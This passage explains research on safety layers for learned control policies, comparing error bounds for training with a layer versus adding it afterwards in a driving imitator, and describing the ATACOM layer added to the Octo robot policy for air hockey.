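Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, analysed that advantage mathematically. Their imitator acts in a simulator while it learns to drive like a recorded human driver. Let T be the number of steps in a drive and c_max the highest possible cost of a step, where the cost measures poor imitation. Let ε measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the imitator's distribution of states and actions differs from the human driver's.

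If the imitator trains with the layer and comes within ε of the demonstrator, their total costs differ by at most

2εT·c_max.

If the imitator comes within ε without the layer and engineers add it later, the bound becomes

(4ε/ν)·T²·c_max,

where ν is the probability of the rarest state that the demonstrator visits. In the worst case, doubling the length of a drive quadruples the second error but only doubles the first.

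Geiger and Straehle use a driving example to show that the quadratic growth can occur. The demonstrator always stays at the same distance behind another car. At each step, the imitator makes a small mistake with probability δ, gets too close and then returns to its place. A layer added after training prevents it from getting too close, so the only safe action left is to move onto the side strip. It never returns, because the training data contain no driving there.

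Suppose δ is 0.001. Without a layer, each mistake takes the imitator away from its proper place for about three steps, which averages about 0.3 steps in every 100. With a layer added after training, the imitator spends about 5 steps of a 100-step drive on the side strip, and about 19 steps of a 200-step drive. An imitator trained with the layer could have learned to return from the side strip or to avoid the mistake.

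The comparison assumes that both ways of training reach the same ε, although the layer could make learning harder. The proofs also assume finite sets of states and actions, and a demonstrator who never needs correcting. In practice, a layer added after training may lead mostly to states that the policy can already handle, and then the policy's errors need not grow this fast.

Training with the layer, rather than adding it afterwards, made only a small difference in an experiment with recorded highway traffic. The imitator's average distance from the human driver's position was 0.57 to 0.60 when it trained with the layer and 0.59 to 0.60 when the layer was added later. Neither version had any collisions, while the same kind of imitator without a layer crashed or left the road in 11% to 13% of drives. The distances cover only four seconds of driving, which leaves little time for errors to build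 up.

### A layer on a general-purpose robot policy

Retraining with a safety layer becomes less practical as policies grow larger and serve more tasks. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) therefore added a layer to Octo, an openly available policy trained on recordings of many robots and tasks. They fine-tuned Octo to play air hockey by imitating an expert that didn't use the layer, so Octo never trained with it.

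The safety layer ATACOM uses the robot's equations of motion to convert each proposed joint movement into one that respects the constraints. The arm had to keep its tool on the table's surface, avoid hitting the table and stay within its joint limits. On the physical robot, Octo with the layer didn't violate these constraints at any stage of fine-tuning, and it scored more often as fine-tuning went on. Without the layer, Octo violated them heavily, and more so with further training, even though the expert's demonstrations were safe. It also scored less often than with the layer.

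In this case, adding the layer after training improved both safety and performance. Keeping the tool on the table is part of playing air hockey well, so the corrections also helped the robot do its task. In the mazes, however, a correction could stop the drone before it reached the goal. Tölle and colleagues didn't train a version of Octo with the layer, so doing that might have improved the results further.

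The layer needs no retraining, but it needs the system's state, its equations of motion, and constraints written as smooth functions. Tölle and colleagues consider this realistic for most robot arms, whose mechanics are well understood. Writing down every constraint for a new scene is harder. A general-purpose policy may accept the instruction to clear a kitchen table, but someone still has to specify which objects the arm must not touch and where they are.
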